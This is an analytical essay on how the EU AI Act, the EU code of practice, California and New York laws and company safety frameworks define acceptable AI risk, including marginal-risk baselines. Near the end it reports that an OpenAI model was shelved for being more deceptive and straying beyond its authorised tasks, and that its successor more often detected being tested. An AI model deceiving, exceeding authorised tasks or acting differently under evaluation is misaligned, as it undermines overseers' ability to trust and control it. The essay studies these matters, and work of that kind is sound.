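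The draft EU AI Act borrowed its requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" from the EU's rules on medical devices, but left out a qualification that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. In 2010, the European Commission had objected to an international medical device standard that treated "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A later European version of the standard left no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when a company could stop reducing risk. One consultancy advised companies to put any consideration of costs in a separate document. In practice, certifiers came to accept up-to-date safety measures as evidence that a company had done everything possible.

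Companies therefore kept weighing costs, but less openly. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred amendments that the European Parliament proposed in 2023, which would have made reasonableness the test. They also wanted regulators and affected people to help decide what is acceptable, since that involves values as well as engineering. Their historical account shows that a strict rule can encourage concealment, but a company can also manipulate an open cost-benefit calculation.

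The final Act dropped "as far as possible" without adopting Parliament's wording on residual risk. Legal scholars disagree about whether "technically feasible" lets companies consider cost. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk with ALARP, while other scholars think the final text permits ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

In the running example, with 10,000 lives at stake, the developer might have to spend up to about £1.2 million per release on the safeguard under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and up to £12 million under ALARP. If "technically feasible" excludes cost altogether, the developer would have to install the safeguard whatever it cost, as long as engineers could build it.

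### The EU code of practice

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice developed by 13 independent experts (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Companies that don't sign the code can comply in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Most of the leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused.

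The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. Every signatory must consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

For each danger, the company must set measurable levels of risk, defined at least partly by what the model can do. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached. The company then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests have missed something, the model improves or someone gets around the safeguards.

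Under the code, if a model's risk isn't acceptable, the company may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has fixed the problem. This makes the code stricter than a rule that covers only releases. But the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them and estimate the probability and severity of harm, though the estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

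The code also recognises the precautionary principle, especially when the science is too incomplete for a full assessment. It lists irreversibility among six features that can help a company identify a systemic risk. But once the company has identified the risk, the same test applies whether or not the harm is reversible. The code therefore mostly reflects the tolerable-risk view, with some precautionary language and no fixed upper limit.

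### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but the law sets no limit on that risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of several kinds of disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

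Publishing a framework is an obligation of result, but it is easy to meet. The law constrains companies mainly by requiring them to keep their own commitments and by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

The law may also give companies a reason to make vague commitments. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to take "appropriate" measures than a promise to stop at a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

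New York came closer to setting a limit on risk. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with rules like California's and removed the ban. The amended law is due to take effect in January 2027.

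Companies could fairly have complained that "unreasonable" gave them little guidance in advance. But negligence law has long used the same idea, and courts have defined it case by case. Courts normally rule after someone has been hurt, so this method is poorly suited to catastrophes.

### Thresholds for capability and for risk

Company frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. When a model reaches one, the company has to add safeguards or stop. A model reaches one of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework if it speeds up AI research enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

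*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compares these capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm directly. For example, a risk threshold might limit how much a model increases the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Aviation and nuclear regulators use such limits.

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they measure what people care about. A capability may turn out to be harmless, and a company that sets capability thresholds may unknowingly accept much more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Risk thresholds also make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing its results, that the risk it found is acceptable. They let the company choose its own safety measures, so a regulator doesn't have to prescribe methods that may soon be out of date.

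The main argument against strict limits on risk is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know more about their models, and governments, which know more about possible attackers. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates themselves, or require companies to ask different outside experts about each step towards a disaster.

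Another objection is that a general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to be responsible for all of them, just as an electricity company can't be responsible for everything its customers do with electricity. A regulator could respond by limiting the obligations to certain dangers, especially single events that cause large-scale harm.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. For example, a risk threshold might allow a model to add at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a biological catastrophe. If ten groups a year would seriously try to cause one with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most about one in a million. To set the capability threshold, testers then have to work out what level of biological skill would raise it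 that much. If there are really 100 such groups, the same capability threshold allows ten times the intended risk.

This compromise lets outsiders see a company's assumptions and dispute the number of groups. But as long as risk estimates remain unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions, not determine them. A company could then find that a capability threshold was too high and still keep it because the capability was very useful. Weighing usefulness against risk in this way follows the consequentialist view, and it would weaken any promise never to exceed the limit.

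### How company frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework an overall score and a score for its risk analysis and evaluation, including whether it specifies how much risk is acceptable.

| Company | Overall | Analysing and evaluating risk |
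|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, so much of the gap doesn't depend on new science.

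Scores for setting a risk tolerance were particularly low. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company stated both the severity and the probability of harm at which it would stop. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and had no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind said its levels for misaligned models were exploratory and attached no acceptance criteria to them.

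Companies scored better on explaining how they decide whether to proceed, with 10 of the 12 getting at least half marks. So readers of these documents can often learn who will decide, but not how much danger that person may accept. Almost no company described asking the public or outside experts what that limit should be.

The scores measure written promises, not behaviour, so a careful company with a poor document could score badly. They also involve judgment. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 21%. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, which came third, and their benchmark comes from an earlier paper that shares an author with the assessment. These are reasons to doubt small differences in rank, but they don't affect the finding that no company had published a limit in terms of probability and severity,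 which anyone can check by reading the frameworks.

### Marginal risk

Several companies measure a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with what is already available. OpenAI and Meta, for instance, focus on dangers that are "net new". OpenAI's 2025 framework also let it relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI publicly disclosed the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

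Judging a model's risk requires some comparison with what would happen without it. Criminals carried out cyberattacks before AI existed, so a developer should answer only for the attacks its model adds. Withholding a model also achieves little if everyone can already download an equally dangerous one. A consequentialist making a single decision should therefore consider marginal risk.

Measuring a model's added risk against a baseline can miss serious risks when the baseline includes other companies' models. Suppose ten companies release equally capable models at about the same time, and with any one of them, terrorists would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Each company can truthfully say that its release adds no risk, because the other nine models would be available anyway. All ten models would therefore pass a test of added risk, even though together they created that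 1 in 1,000 chance.

The baseline can also rise. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be riskier than the most dangerous one on the market by 1 in 100,000. If the first model carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, the second can carry a risk of 2 in 100,000. By the tenth, the risk can reach 1 in 10,000, ten times that of the first, even though every company has followed the rule.

| Situation | Extra risk each company reports | Total risk |
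|---|---|---|
| Ten equally dangerous models, and attackers need only one | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten increasingly dangerous models, and attackers use the worst | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same ten models, but each could escape control by itself | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1,800 |

The last row adds up the risks of all ten models. If a new model could cause a catastrophe without anyone's help, an existing model that could do the same doesn't make the new one any safer. Its marginal risk is its entire risk, so comparing it with a competitor's model is a mistake.

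Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the industry's standards weaken over time. Regulators could keep the baseline level of risk from rising by fixing it at a particular date, or by limiting the total risk from all companies.

The EU code bases some duties on how a model compares with others. A company can skip certain duties, such as giving outside evaluators access, if its model is at least about as safe as an accepted reference model. It also doesn't have to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is free to download. That exemption is sensible for one company, but it lets the least careful company to publish a model lower the security duties of all the others.

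### Two decisions in 2026

In its safety policy, Anthropic used to promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. In the new policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was ahead of other developers and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

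The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision.

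Anthropic's argument could be correct, since maxipok can also favour a careful developer staying ahead of a careless one. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are moving ahead, because that is when a company most wants to break it. The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than its competitors, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. Still, withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than leaving it in place with no intention of honouring it.

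California's law allows such changes if the company publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The EU code is less flexible because signatories promise not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, so part of its old commitment still applies under it, although Anthropic continues to write the criteria for unacceptable risk.

OpenAI, by contrast, shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

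This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release for safety, but weaker evidence that the company's system works. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to Astra's safety report, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the new model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. That makes its test results less reassuring. OpenAI could still use the shelved model internally.

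### What each of the five views would change

People who want to reduce risk to a tolerable level would need the fewest changes to existing rules. They would keep the EU code's cycle of testing and improvement, but a regulator would set the upper limit on risk, and companies would have to prove that any further safeguard would be grossly disproportionate. They would also make clear that Article 9 covers dangers nobody can reasonably reduce, because an upper limit matters most for those dangers.

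Consequentialists would object that the rules hardly mention what society loses when a useful model is delayed. They would let the acceptable risk vary with the expected benefits and replace "technically feasible" with a comparison of benefits and drawbacks. They might keep marginal risk as the test for single decisions, but would want governments to judge all the companies' releases together.

Supporters of a right against risk would give the people in danger a much larger role than the EU code does. Under the code, surveys and community consultations are optional ways to gather information, and a company only has to describe whether outsiders influence its decisions. Supporters of the right would require the company to show that the people at risk share fairly in the benefits, and some would require democratic approval. They would extend this protection beyond Europe, since a catastrophe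 could kill people anywhere. They would also reject the excuse that a competitor would have imposed the same risk, just as they would reject a gunman's excuse that another gunman would have fired.

People who want to eliminate harm would object most to the word "acceptable". They could follow Vision Zero and let companies release imperfect systems, but they would treat any remaining risk as a defect and set deadlines for removing it. A stricter version would forbid a model until its developer had removed the danger, which would currently ban the most capable general-purpose systems.

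Supporters of a stricter rule for catastrophes would change the EU code and the American laws but leave Article 9 mostly as it is, because it deals largely with ordinary harms such as unfair hiring. A company would have to explain what makes any sufficiently large and irreversible harm impossible or extremely unlikely, as designers must for practical elimination in nuclear safety. Neither a score of "moderate" nor a comparison with a competitor's model would be enough. Because small risks add up, governments would also need to limit the total risk from all developers, which none of the current rules does.
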